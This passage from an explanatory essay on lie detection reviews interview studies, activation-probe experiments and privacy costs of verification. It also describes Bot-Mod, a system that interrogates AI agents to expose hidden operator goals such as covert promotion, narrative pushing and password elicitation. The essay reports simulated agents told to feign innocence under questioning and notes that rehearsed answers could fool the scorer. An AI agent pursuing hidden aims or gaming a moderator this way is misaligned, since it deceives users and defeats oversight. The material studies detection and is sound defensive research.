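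Parkhouse and Ormerod tested whether unexpected questions help interviewers detect lies during the interview. Ten doctoral students questioned 120 people, half of whom had crossed a campus to collect some boxes and half of whom pretended they had. The interviewers were right 48% of the time after questions the interviewees could expect, 50% after questions about how they had planned the task, and 65% after questions about space and time, such as where the boxes stood in relation to the door. None of these scores differed significantly from chance, though with 40 interviews per condition the study could easily have missed a real improvement. People who later read the transcripts judged the unexpected questions more accurately, which is encouraging for a judge that works from text. But the unexpected questions were harder for honest people by about as much as for liars, whereas the theory predicts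 that liars should struggle more.

Unexpected questions have worked best against false identities. Melis, Ursino and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, gave 30 students five minutes to memorize an invented person's details, then interviewed them along with 30 students who answered as themselves. Everyone could state a date of birth, but the impostors had to work out their zodiac sign. On 12 unexpected questions like this, the impostors made 4.67 errors on average and took 5.9 seconds to begin an answer, compared with 0.87 errors and 1.7 seconds for the honest students. A classifier using errors and response times identified 98% of the participants correctly.

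Much of this advantage would disappear in writing, where a person can look up a zodiac sign and a slow reply has many innocent explanations. *Covert lie detection using keyboard dynamics* adds that an unexpected question stops being effective once people can prepare for it. The approach may also fail for some kinds of lie, including lies about future plans, according to the title of *A reverse order interview does not aid deception detection regarding intentions*.

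### How Bot-Mod questions an AI agent

Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Moderation by Interrogation*, adapted these interview techniques for AI agents. Their system, Bot-Mod, is meant for networks such as Moltbook, where agents post and reply to one another under instructions that only their operators can see. It assumes that an agent has one of five intents:

- organic contribution, or taking part with no hidden aim
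- subtle promotion of a product or service
- narrative pushing, or promoting a political or ideological position while sounding even-handed
- elicitation, or getting others to reveal passwords and similar details
- spam

Bot-Mod combines its estimate before any questions (the prior) with evidence from the answers. In the main tests the moderator was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model.

1. The moderator reads the post and assigns a probability to each intent. These probabilities are far too confident, so the system flattens them. A preference of 99 to 1 between two intents shrinks to less than 2 to 1.
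2. It asks the agent a question. It has up to three, each in one of four fixed wordings: how the agent came to write the post, which links it has shared and where, and whether it can correct the moderator's confident claim that it serves an outside goal.
3. The moderator model then takes on each of the five intents in turn, and the system calculates how probable the agent's actual answer would have been, word by word.
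4. The system compares this figure with the one for typical answers to the same question, and adjusts the probability of each intent.
5. It stops once it is 98% sure either way, or after three answers. It flags the agent if the four hostile intents together have a probability of at least one half.

The fourth step follows this formula:

new weight = old weight × e^(15.4 × (L − B))

L is the average log-probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer under a given intent. B is the same average for typical answers to that question. The researchers measured B on training data after pairing each answer with a different agent's post. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

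Subtracting B corrects for the fact that an intent can make almost any answer look likely. Suppose the instructions for promotion make the moderator model assign high probability to smooth, helpful sentences. Most AI agents write that way, so without the correction even innocent agents would look more like promoters with every reply. The corrected value measures only how much better than usual an intent explains this particular answer. The number 15.4, also fitted to training data, limits the weight of a single answer. An answer can run to 200 tokens, but it counts as though it had about 15.

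A simplified case with only two intents shows how the evidence adds up. Suppose the post gives odds of 1 to 4 that the agent is covertly promoting something, a probability of 20%. Each of three answers is three times as likely from a promoter as from an ordinary participant. If the answers are independent, the odds become

(1/4) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75,

or 6.75 to 1, a probability of 87%. But an agent that repeats one rehearsed cover story three times has really given only one piece of evidence. The odds should then be 3 to 4, or 43%, and the agent should escape the flag. Bot-Mod treats the answers as independent even though they come from the same conversation, so it can become surer than the evidence justifies.

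Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on simulated agents with hidden instructions written by GPT-5. The unfamiliar data came from agents in six communities, such as politics and travel, that were not in the training data. In the table, F1 is a composite score weighted 70% on separating hostile agents from innocent ones and 30% on naming the right intent. The d′ values and the shares caught from the post alone are calculated from the published figures.

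| Data | Method | F1 | Hostile agents caught | Innocent agents flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Post alone | 0.610 | 53% | 7% | 1.6 |
| Familiar | LLM judge reads the answers | 0.655 | 64% | 14% | 1.4 |
| Familiar | Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 67% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Unfamiliar | Post alone | 0.604 | 57% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Unfamiliar | LLM judge reads the answers | 0.661 | 70% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Unfamiliar | Bot-Mod | 0.684 | 58% | 7% | 1.7 |

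Questioning improved discrimination modestly. On familiar data, the judge that read the answers caught more hostile agents mainly because it flagged more agents overall, hostile or not. Good questions and careful scoring seem to depend on each other, as they did for human observers. With Bot-Mod's scoring but random questions, F1 on familiar data was only 0.637. On unfamiliar data, Bot-Mod's lead over the judge was within the margin of error, and the judge caught more hostile agents but raised twice as many false alarms.

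Bot-Mod did better than the judge when agents were told to act benign if a moderator questioned them. The judge's catch rate on familiar data fell from 64% to 53% because it tended to believe the claims of innocence, while Bot-Mod's rose slightly, to 71%. An agent that suddenly protests its good intentions doesn't answer the way an ordinary participant would. But this was a crude attack, and an operator who knew how the scoring worked could have an agent rehearse ordinary answers.

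Dropping the question about links barely changed the scores. The question follows the verifiability approach, but nobody in this experiment opened the links. A moderator that opened them might have learned much more.

The agents ran on three small models and followed instructions much like the ones Bot-Mod uses for scoring, which probably made them easier to classify than agents with real operators. Bot-Mod also chooses from a fixed list of five intents, so it has to assign any new kind of aim to the nearest one. Without any refitting, it still had the best F1 of all the methods tested (0.87, for hostile versus innocent) on simulated recruiters and journalists trying to extract private information. But its low false-positive rate depended on the moderator model. With Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B as the moderator, it flagged 24% to 40% of innocent agents. Even with Qwen3, only about 7% of the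 flags would be correct if one agent in 100 were hostile.

### Comparison with the author's other statements

A judge who sees only one statement can't know how its author usually writes. Effusive praise means little from someone who is effusive about everything. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* raises a related problem with lie-detection experiments. People in these experiments judge many statements in a row and learn what is normal for the set, which an investigator with a single statement can't do.

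In an informal test, the blogger philosophybear tried adding other statements by the same speaker. The test used the collection of descriptions in which each speaker honestly praised someone they liked, honestly criticized someone they disliked, and then lied about both. The classifier was a probe trained on the activations of a small language model, Ministral 3 8B, as it processed the transcripts.

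| What the classifier had | Correct |
|---|---|
| One statement | 238 of 318 (74.8%) |
| Two statements of praise, or two of criticism, by one speaker, exactly one of them a lie | 139 of 159 pairs (87.4%) |
| The same pair, plus the speaker's other two statements, labeled | 149 of 158 pairs (94.3%) |

Earlier prompted models had stayed near chance on these descriptions, but a newer one, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, picked the lie in 69.2% of the pairs (first row), a d′ of about 0.7. These texts evidently contain more signal than the older results suggested.

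Most of the rise from 74.8% to 87.4% comes from the fact that picking the lie from a pair is easier than judging a single statement. A classifier that judges 74.8% of single statements correctly has a d′ of about 1.3, and should pick the lie from a randomly paired truth and lie about 83% of the time. Taking both statements from the same speaker therefore added perhaps five points, which is within the margin of error.

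A different problem with the 94.3% is that a classifier could identify the lie without detecting insincerity. The person a speaker dislikes appears in two statements, the honest criticism and the false praise. If the classifier knows which criticism is honest and can tell which piece of praise concerns the same person, it can infer that this praise is false. A pronoun might be enough if the speaker liked a woman and disliked a man. Philosophybear checked whether the model could match statements about the same person, and it did so for 21 of 79 speakers, fewer than the 26 expected by chance. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model that matched on general similarity would tend to pair the two pieces of praise whoever they described. Philosophybear calls the result provisional.

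The classifier also seems to detect hidden feelings more than lying. When philosophybear trained it on praise and tested it on criticism, it did worse than chance, because false praise is less positive than real praise, and false criticism less negative than real criticism. So it is relevant to feigned affection but might not help with a false claim about a cracked lid.

A proper replication would need new speakers and an analysis fixed in advance. The labeled reference statements should describe different people from the pair under test, and the researchers should remove names and pronouns. They should include speakers who never lied, since a real investigator doesn't know that exactly one of two statements is false. They should also test opinions and product reviews as well as friendships, with a sample large enough to compare groups. In the second test, the classifier was right about 92%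 of the pairs from women and 82% of those from men, with a similar gap between White and Black speakers. Neither gap was statistically significant, but the samples were small.

A peer-reviewed study found a modest benefit from fitting a model to one author. In *A Personal Model of Trumpery*, Van Der Zee, Poppe and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on Donald Trump's fact-checked tweets. It was 74% accurate on tweets it hadn't seen, five percentage points better than general models of deceptive language. The labels record whether a tweet was factually correct, not whether Trump believed it. PsyPost also quotes the caveat that Trump probably didn't write every tweet.

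A site could compare the kettle complaint with its author's other writing only if it had earlier reviews that it already knew to be honest or fake, and few shoppers have such a record. An employer or a police force could collect this material more easily, or get people to produce it. Philosophybear published the method as a warning, expecting this kind of lie detection to mostly give powerful institutions more power over everyone else.

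### Records and people who have none

*The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* concludes that the best sign of a lie is still a contradiction with something else the person has said or with independent evidence. It recommends the strategic use of evidence, in which interviewers gradually reveal what they know only after the person has given a free account. A liar who doesn't know what the interviewer has seen is more likely to contradict it. In experiments with staged crimes, this timing greatly increased the number of contradictions from guilty participants.

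A shopping site could do the same by asking when and where the customer bought the kettles before mentioning its order records. But innocent participants in the experiments contradicted the evidence too. A customer who gives the wrong month may just have misremembered, so a mismatch is a reason to look further.

Records are most useful when the text itself provides little evidence. Meng and colleagues found that neither people nor models could recognize AI-written reviews, and they warn that any review system without trustworthy purchase verification is open to mass fraud. But even a verified buyer may be insincere, and an account's history is little help in judging someone who posts only once.

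People can also forge documents. Melis and colleagues mention that an attacker in the 2016 Brussels metro bombing had crossed several countries under false names and entered Italy posing as a former Inter Milan footballer. The fake employee badge in the food delivery hoax is another example. A document is much stronger evidence when the checker can confirm it with its issuer.

Some honest people have no proof of purchase, perhaps because they received the kettle as a gift, paid cash or lost the receipt. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 complaints are fake, and that 80% of honest authors but only 10% of fakers can supply an order number. If the site deleted every complaint without an order number, it would remove 90 fake complaints and 180 honest ones, so two-thirds of the deleted complaints would be honest.

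Requiring proof also reduces privacy, because an order number connects a complaint to a name, an address and a payment card. That may not matter much to someone reviewing a kettle, but it could deter a patient reviewing a clinic or an employee describing an unsafe factory, both of whom may have good reason to stay anonymous. Checking account histories is even more intrusive, because it links years of posts by people who are mostly honest. A site can limit the harm by confirming a purchase without publishing or keeping the details, and by labeling unverified complaints instead of deleting them. Readers would then have to decide how much to trust the 270 complaints without an order number, of which 90 are fake.
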